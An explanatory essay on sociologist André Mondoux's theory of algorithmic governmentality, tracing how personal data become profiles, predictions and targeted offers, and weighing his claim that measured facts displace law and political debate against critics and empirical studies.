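# André Mondoux on algorithmic governmentality and the governance of society by data

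## Who André Mondoux is and the ideas he builds on

André Mondoux is a sociologist and a professor at the École des médias, the media school of the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM). He studies how society changes when computers record much of what people do, and companies and governments use those records to predict what they will do next. He and several UQAM colleagues argue that this prediction has become a way of governing that draws its norms from measured behaviour instead of law and political debate. They call this algorithmic governmentality, a term from the Belgian scholars Rouvroy and Berns (2013), who set out the idea in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*. Most of the remaining theory comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault and from Michel Freitag, a Swiss-born sociologist who taught at UQAM.

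### Career and main texts

By 2017 Mondoux had worked around digital technology for more than thirty years, partly as a specialist journalist, according to the biographical note in George and Hübner's edited collection *[Méta]morphoses numériques de la culture et des médias* (2017). At UQAM he founded the Groupe de recherche sur l'information et la surveillance au quotidien (GRISQ), a research group on information and everyday surveillance. The word "everyday" reflects his interest in how surveillance becomes banal. In *Plateformes, IA générative et régulation algorithmique*, its call for papers for a May 2025 conference, GRISQ dates its specialism from 2011 and treats Rouvroy and Berns's article as an essential reference in the field.

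Some of GRISQ's work is more concrete than the theory. Lavoie-Moore (2024), who worked on several of the group's reports, lists a 2017 report on the actors and discourse of the data economy, a 2018 portrait of Québec's AI sector and a 2019 network analysis of AI actors in Montréal. In spring 2018, the group also held *Chambre de verre* ("Glass Room"), an exhibition at UQAM about data collection and surveillance, which the research site *Privacy enhancing technologies* announced.

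Mondoux wrote most of the texts that carry the argument with one to three co-authors, and the order of the names varies. In 2015 Maxime Ouellet, Marc Ménard, Maude Bonenfant and Mondoux published "Big Data et quantification de soi", on Big Data and the practice of measuring oneself in numbers, in the *Canadian Journal of Communication*. By Big Data they mean the whole process of producing, circulating, capturing and processing mass data, not only large datasets. In 2016 the same four, with Ménard listed first, published an article on Big Data and governmentality in *Interfaces numériques*, in an issue that Caccamo and Catoir-Brisson (2016) edited under the title *Métamorphoses des écrans*. A chapter on cybernetics and social control followed in 2017 in George and Hübner's collection. The collection's table of contents lists Ouellet, Mondoux and Ménard, but the chapter's first page adds Bonenfant,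 so all four probably wrote it. Ménard is an economist and Bonenfant a semiologist (she studies signs and meaning), which partly explains the range of the vocabulary.

Mondoux and Ménard (2018) edited *Big Data et société*, GRISQ's first collective volume, and Ménard and Mondoux (2024) edited *Intelligence artificielle et société*. They also wrote a chapter on technology, society and cyberspace for Pierre and Jaafar's *Médias sociaux* (2020). *Laurence Grondin Robillard*, a staff page from CRICIS, the UQAM research centre to which GRISQ belongs, lists two other studies that Mondoux co-wrote, a 2022 pilot project on opaque algorithms in political communication and a 2023 chapter on automated political messages on Facebook.

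Mondoux wrote less alone than with others. His only solo text in the 2018 book is chapter 8, on the Internet of things (ordinary objects that send data over a network), whose subtitle translates as "epistemology of a democracy without society". In the 2024 book, he wrote only the introduction, with Ménard. In the 2016 article, Ménard and colleagues cite his earlier solo pieces, from 2009 and 2011, on hyperindividualism, the outlook of people who reject disciplinary authority and want to create themselves by and for themselves. Nearly all the other arguments attributed to him come from texts he wrote with one to three coauthors.

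### Governmentality and regimes of truth

Foucault's word *governmentality* covers the ways of reasoning and the techniques that guide people's conduct, whether the state or someone else uses them. For example, a railway that wants fewer people on the eight o'clock train is more likely to sell a cheaper ticket after half past nine than to ban some passengers. It counts passengers to work out when trains are most crowded. That count supplies the reasoning, and the cheaper fare is the technique, which leads many people to travel later without being ordered to.

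The railway also fits a distinction of Foucault's that Rouvroy and Berns use. Law forbids and discipline prescribes, whereas what Foucault called security lets things move (people, goods, even air) and regulates the movement from within. Rouvroy and Berns treat algorithmic governmentality as a form of security, although they think it breaks with earlier forms in some respects.

A *regime of truth* is the set of rules by which a society decides what counts as true and who may say it. An employee with a fever knows she is ill, but the payroll office doesn't accept this as knowledge until a doctor signs a form. If payroll accepted a wristband reading instead, the regime would have changed, even with the same fever. In the lecture that Ménard and colleagues quote, Foucault says that those who govern cannot rely on wisdom alone and always tie their decisions to some body of knowledge that passes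 for true.

The four co-authors adapt Foucault's ideas into a list of things to look for in any system of data: the rules under which data arise and circulate, the relations of power those rules set up, the regime of truth that results, and the sort of person who recognises that regime and goes along with it. To describe this person, they use Foucault's remark that "subject" has two meanings, someone under another's control and someone attached to an identity through self-knowledge. A social media account is a decent example of both, because the user builds an identity with it while the platform uses it to sort her.

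### Rouvroy and Berns on algorithmic governmentality

Rouvroy and Berns define algorithmic governmentality as a type of rationality based on the automated collection, aggregation and analysis of mass data, so as to "model, anticipate and affect possible behaviours in advance". They call this rationality "(a)normative or (a)political", with the brackets, because it appears to have no norms or politics when its norms seem to arise from reality itself. They say outright that designers still have intentions and clients still have demands, so they do not claim that the machines run themselves. They also do not reduce people to data. They argue that power acts on people less through their bodies or consciences and more through the profiles that software attaches to them.

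They break the process into three stages: collecting data, mining it for correlations, and acting on the behaviour that the correlations predict. They add that these stages overlap in practice and are more effective as a result.

Governments gather data for security and budgeting, firms for marketing, and scientists for research, while individuals voluntarily post a good deal about themselves. Collection is automatic and unsorted, and the data are stored by default, before anyone knows what they will be used for. Rouvroy and Berns describe the data as traces that people abandon more than hand over, which weakens the idea that anyone consented. Each trace also loses its context. A purchase, a journey or the use of a particular word becomes a signal with no meaning of its own, which is why people tolerate leaving it behind. This also makes the data look objective, since traces so scattered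 and unintended hardly seem able to mislead.

Data mining then searches the collected data for correlations. Traditional statisticians began with a hypothesis and tested it, whereas machine learning, as Rouvroy and Berns describe it, produces hypotheses from the data with very little human intervention. They accept correlations as such, but ask people to keep doubting them, to distinguish correlation from cause, and to watch for correlations that become true because somebody acts on them. They also give a political reason for restraint, using the example of insurance. If prices tracked each customer's risk exactly and in real time, customers would no longer share risk, and the idea of insurance would be lost. Whether to share risk is a political choice that more accurate pricing does not settle.

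At the action stage, a profile is applied to a person and may affect a loan, an operation, an insurance premium or a list of suggested purchases. Usually the person cannot see the profile, although she could see most of the individual facts that went into it. Rouvroy and Berns expect action to target people's surroundings more and more, making disobedience unlikely without anyone having to forbid it.

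Their worked example is an air ticket. A traveller looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa leaving in three days and finds a price of 180 euros. She searches elsewhere, finds nothing better, and returns half an hour later to find the price is 230. The site has classed her as a "captive traveller", someone who needs the ticket and will pay. The increase alarms her, and she buys quickly before the price rises again. On a different computer with a different network address, the fare is still 180. The example shows clearly what they mean by provoking an action before the person has formed a wish, but it is weak evidence of how common this is. They name no airline and report no test, and fares change for other reasons too.

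In their account, such systems are also hard to discredit because a failed prediction becomes new data that refines the model. In fraud or terrorism screening, a false alarm does not even count as a failure, because the aim is to miss no true case, however many innocent people the system flags.

Rouvroy and Berns contrast profiling with the older statistics of Adolphe Quetelet, the nineteenth-century Belgian statistician who invented the "average man". Quetelet treated the average as both a description and an ideal. He wrote in 1836 that a person who combined all the qualities of the average man of the time would represent everything great, beautiful and good. Individuals then stood nearer to this standard or further from it. Profiling instead relates many measurements to one another and gives each person her own profile, which changes as new data arrive. It needs no average man, and someone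 far from every average causes no difficulty as long as the system can predict her behaviour.

A second contrast matters more for the political argument. Rouvroy and Berns borrow it from Alain Desrosières, a historian of statistics, who held that official figures rest on conventions about which things to treat as equivalent. To calculate the unemployment rate, for example, somebody had to decide whether a person who works six hours a week counts as unemployed, and others can object to that decision. People can therefore debate the figure itself as well as use it in public debate. Rouvroy and Berns say that data mining is no longer anchored in any convention, so it gives people no such decision to object to.

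That last claim seems too strong. Somebody still chooses which clicks to log and which outcome the model should predict, and those choices are conventions too. Rouvroy and Berns partly concede this when they write that machines carry their designers' view of the world. It is more defensible to say that the conventions still exist, but inside a company's software, where few people can find and dispute them.

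### Freitag's three ways in which societies maintain themselves

Mondoux takes his long historical view from Freitag. In *Dialectique et société* (1986), Freitag asks how a society keeps itself going over time and holds its members to common norms, a process he calls reproduction. In every period, this depends partly on symbolic mediation, the shared meanings through which people relate to one another and picture their society as a whole. The source of the binding norms changes from one period to another.

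In *cultural-symbolic reproduction*, which Freitag associates with premodern societies, people inherit norms with their culture, typically through myth. In *politico-institutional reproduction*, a modern society debates and enacts its own rules through political institutions. Freitag calls this the "institutionalisation of the capacity for institutionalisation", meaning that modern societies set up bodies, such as parliaments, to make and change rules. In *decisional-operational reproduction*, which comes next, systems manage social life directly by forecasting and adjusting. Ménard and Mondoux's chapter for Pierre and Jaafar quotes a passage in which Freitag says that society still produces itself continuously, but now by reacting instead of reflecting.

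The day of rest shows what a norm looks like under each (the example is not Freitag's). In a village that keeps the Sabbath, people don't work that day because God rested on it, and nobody voted on the rule. A parliament that passes a Sunday closing law may well be adopting the old custom, but the rule now has a date, a text and opponents, and the next parliament can repeal it. A retail chain's scheduling software assigns Sunday shifts to match a forecast of customer numbers, without reference to a commandment or a law. If the forecast changes on Thursday, so do the shifts. Staff can complain that the forecast was wrong, but it is much harder for them to argue that Sunday ought to be a day off, because the system has no input for that kind of claim.

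A real supermarket may well be governed by a custom, a law and a scheduling program at the same time. Freitag's scheme allows for some of this overlap. Ménard and colleagues note that the modern way reworked shared symbols into formal law rather than destroying them. So the claim that one way of maintaining society succeeds another has to be about which one dominates, and that is difficult to measure. Freitag also wrote his book before the web existed. Mondoux and his co-authors extend his idea of decisional-operational reproduction to social media and Big Data.

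### What Mondoux and his co-authors combine

In the 2016 article, Ménard and colleagues say they are combining political economy with algorithmic governmentality, which few others had tried. By political economy they mean the study of how value and power are produced, distributed, exchanged and consumed. Rouvroy and Berns recognise that firms collect data for profit, as the air ticket example shows, but ownership is not their main subject. The UQAM authors ask who acquires rights over personal data and who earns money from the profiles.

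Ménard and colleagues use Freitag's periods to place algorithmic governmentality in history. They treat it as a present-day form of decisional-operational reproduction, and they describe the move away from politico-institutional reproduction as a passage between two "regimes of truth", a term they take from Foucault.

The mix of ideas varies with the co-authors. The 2017 chapter in George and Hübner's collection, with Ouellet as first author, treats capitalism as the driver of the process and uses language close to Marx's. The 2020 chapter in Pierre and Jaafar's book, which Ménard and Mondoux wrote without the other two, emphasizes the belief that technology is neutral and the hyperindividualism that makes this belief attractive.

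The thinkers Mondoux builds on also differ in what worries them most. Like the UQAM group, Rouvroy and Berns fear for public space and common experience, but they worry more that algorithms smother what they call the disparate, the differences of scale and kind that people need to become distinct individuals. Followers of Freitag worry most about losing a shared picture of society as a whole. A person can hold both worries, since people have little to debate together unless they differ. But the worries suggest different responses, protecting what does not fit in the first case and rebuilding the institutions that decide for everyone in the second.

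## How personal data become predictions and targeted messages

In *Big Data, gouvernementalité et industrialisation des médiations symboliques et politico-institutionnelles*, Ménard, Mondoux, Ouellet and Bonenfant (2016) describe a loop in how personal data are used. People leave data behind when they use social media, and companies assemble the data into profiles and use them to choose who receives which offer. Anyone who responds to an offer produces more data, which restarts the loop. The authors divide the loop into five stages: production and circulation, capture and storage, profiling, correlation and prediction, and capturing attention to steer action. As they trace these stages, they ask their four questions: which rules govern the data, who gains power, what people accept as true, and what kind of person results.

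A company needs rights over data before it can sell anything made from them. The authors cite Facebook's terms as of December 2015, under which users gave the company a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use what they posted. In their view, such licences leave platforms free to accumulate data and build profiles. This part of the argument is weaker than it seems, because the clause they quote covers only content that users publish, such as photos, and not the record of what they clicked, which probably matters at least as much for profiling.

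They call the process industrial because, like a factory, it involves heavy investment, machines that do the work, and specialised tasks. Ménard and colleagues report that scholars disagree about where the value comes from, but they don't settle the dispute. Some scholars treat what users do as unpaid labour, while others think that platforms turn users' feelings into a reputation that raises the platforms' stock market value.

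In an invented example, a fitness app has 1,000 users, who post their walks and runs and see advertisements.

### Production and storage

The first stage collects whatever people do on a connected device, whether or not they mean to record it. When one user of the app walks four kilometres at 6.40 in the morning, the app records the time, the distance and the route, but not whether she loves the quiet or couldn't sleep. According to Ménard and colleagues, this stage produces data cut off from their context and from any ethical value, neither good nor bad, true nor false.

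The rules at this stage favour more data. As more people use the platform, they post more, which makes it more useful and attracts more users. Economists call this a network effect. The platform gains power by appropriating the data and by designing the form that people fill in. It chooses the categories, such as age, sex and consumer tastes, before people describe themselves. People accept as true that the tool is neutral and open to everyone, that all content is equally valid, and that the more it circulates, the better.

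The authors attribute the amount of personal data people supply to hyperindividualism, which is the rejection of authority and the wish to create oneself. People who no longer get an identity from a church, a trade or a family have to build one and show it to others, so Mondoux does not equate hyperindividualism with vanity. Users feel free to say anything, because no authority can forbid it, and also obliged to say everything, because an authentic person holds nothing back. The authors compare this pressure to confession, which Foucault understood as an obligation to tell the truth about oneself.

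Hyperindividualism can be confused with methodological individualism, the sociological approach of explaining society by starting from individuals. In a footnote to *Médias sociaux, idéologie invisible et réel*, Ouellet, Mondoux and Ménard (2014) define hyperindividualism as a historical state of social relations and methodological individualism as a way of studying them. They add that methodological individualism fits the promise of social media well, since the name "social media" suggests that individuals come first and then produce "the social" with a neutral tool.

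This seems a plausible but incomplete account of why people post. The 2016 article is theoretical and includes no interviews with users, and many people post photos to keep in touch with relatives who live far away. The circuit doesn't depend on this explanation, because a phone that logs its owner's location produces data whatever the owner thinks about authority.

At the second stage, software cleans the data, puts them into a standard format and stores them in a database, where a company can search and compare the records. The provider gains power because it chooses what to keep and is the only one that can see everyone's data. The categories in the database also determine the boxes on the screen at the first stage.

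The stored records are called "raw data", meaning data that await processing. Ménard and colleagues argue that people come to treat these data as reality itself and conclude that more data will always give a better understanding of it, which gives the user another reason to record everything all the time. Rouvroy makes a similar point in a published debate with the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, Rouvroy and Stiegler (2015), *Le régime de vérité numérique*. Data scientists put a lot of work into making data "raw", mostly by removing whatever tied them to a particular life, so the sleepless walk and the happy one are identical in the app's database.

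### Profiles, dashboards and identity

Profiling assembles the stored records into a description of a person's characteristics and preferences. The authors compare this profile to a photo. The provider can sell the profile to an advertiser looking for a certain type of customer. The profile is worth more if the provider updates it almost instantly or adds data bought from other companies. The provider can also make several profiles of the same person to suit different buyers. Our walker might be an "early riser" for a coffee brand and a "health-conscious woman" for an insurer.

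Some of the data then return to her on what the authors call a *dashboard*, a screen that shows her behaviour and performance as numbers. Their examples are steps walked, calories eaten, progress towards a target weight and Facebook's count of friends. The dashboard also works as a mirror in which she recognises herself, and it sets targets, so she produces more data in trying to meet them. The authors add that the image of a dashboard encourages her to feel in control, like a driver.

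Here they distinguish *identity*, who a person takes herself to be, from *identification*, the set of categories by which a system recognises and sorts her. The dashboard encourages her to mistake identification for identity. She started walking to clear her head, but after some months she thinks of herself as someone who walks 10,000 steps a day and feels she has let herself down at 8,000.

The profile seems true because numbers seem objective and because she produced them herself, but neither reason is good enough. A step counter can be accurate while the label "health-conscious" is wrong, since somebody at the company decided which numbers justify that label. The company also selects what to send back to her, which is the authors' point about power. She sees her steps, but probably not the label or the price an insurer would pay for it.

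They describe the resulting person as someone who feels complete at every moment yet free to change at will, which suits an economy that prizes flexible workers and consumers. This person also comes to see society as a patchwork of communities, one of which is tailored to her. Rouvroy doubts that such a group is much of a community. In her debate with Stiegler, she observes that an online bookshop recommends what "people like you" have bought, but that you have no chance of ever meeting them.

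### Predictions that confirm themselves

The fourth stage matches profiles with commercial offers, mostly by looking for similar users. If people who resemble the walker bought running shoes, she becomes a good target for running shoes. The result is a choice of who will see which offer.

The provider gains power as the go-between for users and advertisers. As more users reveal their tastes, the service attracts more advertisers, whose money pays for improvements that attract more users. Few others can afford the tools for profiling. The authors cite research and development spending in 2014, which was $2.67 billion at Facebook, or 21% of its revenue, and $692 million at Twitter, or 49%. These figures cover all research, not only profiling, but they give an idea of the gap in resources between a platform and its users.

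Suppose the app now shows all 1,000 users an advertisement for running shoes. A hundred of them regularly walk before seven in the morning, and 20 of these click. Of the other 900, 18 click. The system therefore selects early walkers as the audience and shows the next advertisement only to them. Again, 20 of them click.

| Invented example | Users who saw the advertisement | Clicks | Click rate |
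|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, early walkers | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Round 1, everyone else | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Round 2, early walkers | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Round 2, everyone else | 0 | 0 | unknown |

The company had a good reason to do this, because it showed the advertisement only five times for each click in round 2, compared with about 26 times in round 1. But early walkers, who made 20 of the 38 clicks in round 1 (about 53%), made all of the clicks in round 2 because nobody else had a chance to click. Anyone who reads only the list of clicks will think the profile has become much more accurate. The 18 others who were interested no longer appear in the data, and if half of the 900 took up running next month, the list would look the same.

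In this example only the record has changed, not people's tastes. Ménard and colleagues describe a stronger effect, a self-fulfilling prophecy in which companies intervene today in the name of a future they have predicted and so help to bring it about. An example would be months of shoe advertisements turning early walkers into keen runners, whose click rate then rose to 30%. Ménard and colleagues offer no measurements to show that this happens. A company can check for the weaker effect by showing the advertisement to 100 of the other 900 users, chosen at random. If nothing has changed, about two will click. Advertisers do run such tests, so the loop is not always as closed as the theory suggests.

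The authors trace the thinking behind this stage to Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics and used statistical series to anticipate the future. They object that the past then determines what comes next and leaves little room for anything singular or improbable. Prediction still reassures the user, because she can follow her whims and feel that she lives in a rational, efficient world where her next pleasure will be ready.

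### Signs that trigger an action

At the last stage, the company sends the matched offer through the same screen where the data originated. It also automates ordering, billing and delivery to minimise the steps and time between reaction and purchase. Any resulting click or sale becomes new data. The authors introduce this stage with Foucault's definition of power as an action upon other people's actions. Nobody forces the walker to buy shoes, but the app shows them to her at 7.30, just after her walk, and lets her buy them with one tap.

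To explain how such a message works, they borrow the idea of *a-signifying signs* from the sociologist Maurizio Lazzarato. These signs trigger an action or a reaction instead of conveying a meaning. Rouvroy and Berns use the same idea and quote an example from the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. A daydreaming driver steers and brakes correctly, responding to the road without interpreting it, until some signal brings her attention back. A phone's buzz can work in this way when someone reaches for the phone before wondering who is calling.

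The claim that the signs mean nothing is harder to apply to a whole advertisement, because the walker has to recognise a shoe and understand a price. Rouvroy and Berns accept that social networks are full of meaningful signs for the people who use them. One of the 2016 authors later gave meaning a much larger place. Crémier, Bonenfant and Lafrance St-Martin (2019), in *Données brutes ou hypersymboles*, treat digital data as signs throughout, and ask how, for whom and for what purpose they become meaningful. They argue that data only seem to be a direct image of the world, and that this illusion helps to give data their authority. Their argument fits the critique of "raw data" well, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the signs mean nothing. One could still claim, more narrowly, that the company doesn't need to know what the message meant to the walker as long as it can count her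 click.

Jauréguiberry (2015), in *Les technologies de communication*, cites the sociologist Dominique Cardon, who found that predictive algorithms work only when very little time passes between a suggestion and the action that confirms it, as with a link and a click. They work poorly when users have time to think. This gives companies a practical reason to shorten the time between a suggestion and a purchase, even if one rejects the theory of signs.

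Ménard and colleagues think the click also completes the confusion of identity and identification. The company sends an offer addressed to the profile, and by buying, the walker confirms the match and behaves like the customer in the photo. The researchers see the same logic in "personal branding", the marketing advice that people should manage, develop and optimise themselves like products.

### Does this power bypass people or shape them?

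Rouvroy and Berns describe a similar process but seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the person. In 2013 they wrote that algorithmic governmentality "produces no subjectivation" and that it bypasses reflexive human subjects. By subjectivation they mean the process of becoming a subject who can reflect on herself and answer for herself. The system works without anyone having to explain who she is or what she might become. For the UQAM authors, by contrast, this form of government needs a certain kind of person, and the circuit helps to produce her.

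A few pages later, however, Rouvroy and Berns soften their position and reject the idea that the individual is simply dissolving. They say that social networks produce "hyper-subjects", for whom making a self has become an obsession or even a reason to live. They worry that real occasions for becoming a subject are growing rarer. The system deals with a person's "statistical double", a set of correlations with which she has no relationship, so she can neither endorse nor resist it.

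The UQAM authors liken posting on social media to confessing. Rouvroy and Berns, by contrast, say that the confessional made people examine their souls, whereas algorithmic government gives them nothing comparable to work on. In a footnote, they concede that people in the "Quantified Self" movement, who track their own bodies and habits, resemble the sinner at confession. But they call such experiments still rare and argue that the experiments refine a self that already exists.

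Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups look at different parts of the circuit. Rouvroy and Berns look mainly at the company's profile of the walker, which she never sees. The UQAM authors pay more attention to the dashboard, which she checks every evening. Both descriptions can be true of her, since the company sorts her without asking her anything and she builds an identity from the few numbers it sends back. Phones and watches now routinely count steps, so the 2013 footnote looks less marginal than it did. Rouvroy had already moved closer to the UQAM view by her debate with Stiegler, where she finds it very worrying that people come to see themselves only as quantities.

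Ménard and colleagues think all this amounts to a new regime of truth. Rouvroy instead sees a crisis of such regimes, because a truth in Foucault's sense has to pass some test, inquiry or examination, and a correlation can be used without passing any. The invented app supports her view, since it excluded 900 people after a single round and never checked again.

### Jauréguiberry's objection

The French sociologist Francis Jauréguiberry accepts much of this description but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *L'individu hypermoderne face aux big data* (2017), he hypothesizes that repeatedly encountering one's own profile can strengthen autonomy. The profile shows a person as a set of quantities and uses. If she finds this picture too limited, she may start to ask what she wants her life to mean, and then choose according to her ethical and moral principles as well as her interests.

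People have always been defined from outside by their status and roles. In his 2015 article, Jauréguiberry follows the sociologist Georg Simmel in arguing that modern individuals never completely match this definition and that something in them resists it. Digital measurement makes the definition far more detailed, and he expects the resistance to grow with it. His example is a scene from the film *Apollo 13* in which doctors on the ground watch the astronauts' heart rates and suggest that they relax while they are fighting for their lives. The commander tears off his sensors to regain control of himself.

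Jauréguiberry's evidence comes from studies of people who disconnect on purpose. They switch off their phones at certain hours, check their email only now and then, or refuse to share their location. He distinguishes them from people with burnout, who stop because they can't go on. Some who disconnect by choice want only a rest, but others use the time to reflect on their lives and may return to the technology with clearer purposes. These studies are good evidence that people can step back, but weaker evidence for the 2017 hypothesis, because most of these people were reacting to too many messages rather than to a profile.

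Granjon, Nikolski and Pharabod studied self-trackers through interviews and online observation. In *Métriques de soi et self-tracking*, they describe personal measurements as techniques people use to watch and transform themselves. Numbers can therefore prompt reflection, but the dashboard is also designed to encourage people to watch themselves in order to improve a number.

The 2016 article came out before Jauréguiberry's, so any reply has to be inferred from it. The reply would probably be that the walker reflects on a picture the company has selected for her. She may decide to walk less and read more, but if she sets a reading goal in another app, she has only changed the data she supplies. Her wish to be the author of her own life is the same hyperindividualist wish that brought her into the circuit.

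The argument about selection is strong, because people cannot think critically about a label they have never seen. The argument about autonomy is weaker, because no behaviour could count against the theory if both obeying the dashboard and questioning it confirm it. A fairer test would show some users the profiles that advertisers buy and others only the usual dashboard, then compare how many in each group change their settings, ignore offers or leave. Jauréguiberry's hypothesis predicts a clear difference between the groups.

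A deeper disagreement would remain. In 2011 Jauréguiberry and Serge Proulx urged sociologists to stop thinking of society as a unit and to see it as the passing result of what people do. Ouellet and colleagues criticised them in 2014, arguing that critics who give up the idea of society as a whole can no longer explain how it shapes the individuals in it. On their view, one person's reflection cannot be enough. If the walker deletes the app, the company still sorts the other 999 users by the same categories.

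## Why he says measured facts replace law and political debate

In a hypothetical rural council, councillors normally decide bus routes by arguing about who ought to be able to reach the hospital or the college, and then voting. This time the council buys a system that uses phone locations to work out where people already travel, and draws the routes to match. The buses are fuller than before. But in one remote village the residents without cars mostly stay at home, so the data show little travel and the village gets no bus, without anyone having argued that it shouldn't have one.

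Mondoux and his co-authors think government in general is moving in this direction. They make the case in the conclusion of the 2016 article by Ménard and colleagues and, more bluntly, in the same four authors' 2017 chapter on cybernetics and social control. Neither text numbers its steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Politics needs a gap between how things are and how they ought to be, because that gap is what people debate.
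2. Profiling closes the gap by taking its norms from measured facts.
3. Systems that act on predictions produce or prevent conduct before anyone can contest it.
4. Collective deliberation then has nothing left to decide, except how to manage things efficiently.

### How a fact becomes a norm

Mondoux starts from Freitag's view that modern societies debate and enact their own rules. A law against speeding only makes sense because some people speed. Drivers may find the limit too low while parents near a school find it too high, and both are arguing about the gap between what happens and what should happen. The 2017 chapter quotes Freitag's claim that living together requires minimal agreement about what is good, just and reasonable, or at least an accepted way of handling disagreement.

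Both texts quote the French legal scholar Alain Supiot to explain how profiling closes the gap. He wrote in 2010 that the law no longer stands above the facts and that the task is now to "infer the norm from the measurement of facts". The chapter applies this first to neoliberal governance and then to algorithms. American traffic engineers have long inferred a norm from measurements without Big Data. They set many speed limits near the speed that 85% of drivers don't exceed, so if drivers speed up, the limit may rise too.

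Profiling can go further and give each person a separate norm. The chapter quotes IBM's marketing claim that customers no longer want to belong to a "segment" and expect firms to treat them as individuals. The authors see a new kind of discrimination in this apparent freedom from conformity, because a seller can now set prices by sex, age, income or ethnic origin.

They also quote Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, who wrote in 2008 that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves". According to the 2016 article, this would change politics. Any picture of society as a whole used to be somebody's interpretation, which other people could dispute. Promoters of Big Data offer a picture that seems to need only more data, with no interpreter.

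The chapter distinguishes between acting on a prediction to produce a behaviour early and acting on it to prevent one. Its example of the first is an Amazon patent for starting a delivery before the customer has paid. *Des logiques algorithmiques au service du capital et contre la démocratie* (Berthier, 2024), an interview with the Canadian researchers Jonathan Martineau and Jonathan Durand Folco, gives a good example of the second. Martineau describes insurers that are testing sensors in cars. Careful drivers pay less, a driver who runs a red light could see the premium rise at once, and the insurer could stop the car from starting if the owner hasn't paid. Someone who gets a speeding fine can dispute the facts or even the limit in court, but a court has no offence to judge if the car never starts.

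The 2017 chapter concludes that algorithmic governmentality "marks the end of politics". The 2016 conclusion is slightly more cautious, warning of a "dangerous path" toward a society that its managers model as a self-regulating machine with a built-in purpose, which leaves no room for opposed political camps. The authors follow the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that politics consists of such conflict. They also fear that people will cease to be citizens, because a participant who only reacts to prompts is no longer a citizen.

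Mondoux took up the theme as sole author in his 2018 chapter on the Internet of things. The publisher's description of Mondoux and Ménard's book lists a tendency for facts to replace laws among the book's concerns. Judging only by the title, the "democracy without society" in the chapter's subtitle seems to be a democracy in which people's devices constantly register what they want, but nobody pictures the society they belong to.

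### Why the 2017 chapter worries more about public life than privacy

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data on a huge scale. Many commentators saw the beginnings of totalitarianism in the state's power to watch everyone. Ouellet, Mondoux and their co-authors also see a totalitarian tendency, but they locate it mainly in capitalism. They argue that market value imposes its logic on every part of life and displaces political institutions, partly by putting numbers on things that can't be quantified, such as friendship or love.

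The chapter supports this with history. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek described the market as a huge machine for passing information to buyers and sellers. The authors regard this as the moment when cybernetics, the science of control through communication, entered economics. But they argue that large firms use marketing to plan demand rather than leave it to free choice, because new technology requires too much investment to wait and see what people will buy. Big Data is the newest tool for this planning. According to the chapter, the NSA's methods for identifying possible terrorists descend from work by IBM mathematicians who analysed shopping barcodes in the 1990s, although it cites no source.

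The authors borrow the term "inverted totalitarianism" from the American political theorist Sheldon Wolin. Twentieth-century totalitarian states kept their populations permanently mobilised. In the inverted kind, capital dominates the state, and the population loses interest in politics because it prefers entertainment. The state hands some of its disciplinary power to entertainment companies, whose apps collect the data.

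The bus example shows why they put privacy second. The council could ask for consent, remove every name and delete the records after a month. Residents would then have little reason to complain about privacy, but the village would still have no bus and no meeting at which to ask for one. I think this is the best point in the chapter, and it applies to many systems that handle personal data lawfully.

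The ranking of dangers is less convincing. A state that reads people's messages can also arrest them, and people who fear arrest tend not to speak at meetings, so privacy protects public life as well. The chapter doesn't compare the harm that states and companies have done. "Totalitarianism" is also a strong word for a system that four professors can attack in print. Wolin acknowledges the difference by adding "inverted", but without terror and a single party, the word keeps little of its usual meaning.

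### Somebody still chooses the norm

The weakest step is the claim that profiling takes its norms from facts. Suppose a bank's model estimates that an applicant has an 8% chance of not repaying a loan. That estimate doesn't settle whether the bank should lend. If the bank earns *G* when a customer repays and loses *L* when she doesn't, lending at risk *S* is profitable on average when

*G*(1 − *S*) > *L* × *S*, which is the same as *S* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

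With a profit of €300 and a loss of €5,000, the cut-off is 300/5,300, or about 5.7%, so the bank refuses her. A public lender might decide that a repaid loan also benefits the borrower by €500. Its cut-off would then be 800/5,800, or about 13.8%, and she would get the loan. The two lenders have the same applicant, data and prediction, but reach different decisions because they judge differently whose benefit counts.

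The bank also chose to predict missed repayments rather than the hardship a refusal causes, just as the council chose to count the journeys people make rather than those they would make if they could. These choices are still political, though such systems hide that.

The 2016 article describes technical systems whose norms are apolitical "in appearance", and the 2017 chapter insists that technology is never neutral. Neither statement fits well with the claim of "the end of politics". A more defensible version of the argument would be that people debate these norms less because the norms look like facts. That claim is about how people behave, and it will be true in some places and false in others. In the American case, engineers had taken the norm straight from measured behaviour, but it became an ordinary political dispute when street safety campaigners noticed the 85% rule and attacked it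 for rewarding drivers who speed.

Acting early doesn't rule out argument either. The driver whose car won't start may have had no chance to object beforehand, but she can complain the same afternoon, and the law may give her grounds to. The more serious harm is probably to people who never learn that a system acted on them, such as someone who was never shown a job advertisement.

### What if the predictions are poor?

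The 2016 article claims that a platform comes to know its users and their future better than they do, but the evidence suggests otherwise for the large events in a person's life.

Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known test, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families from the birth of a child. They gave 160 research teams nearly 13,000 variables about the families, covering the years up to the child's ninth birthday, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen, using a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The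 best models reached only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

This doesn't show that all profiling fails. Predicting the next click is much easier than predicting an eviction six years ahead, and an advertiser can make money from a tiny improvement over chance. But the argument about politics is mostly about loans, benefits and policing, where the decisions are more like predicting an eviction than a click.

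In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) used mathematical models and German data on long-term unemployment to compare making predictions more accurate with giving an agency the capacity to reach more people. They found that extra capacity was often the better investment. The choice between a better model and more caseworkers is an ordinary budget question that a parliament can debate.

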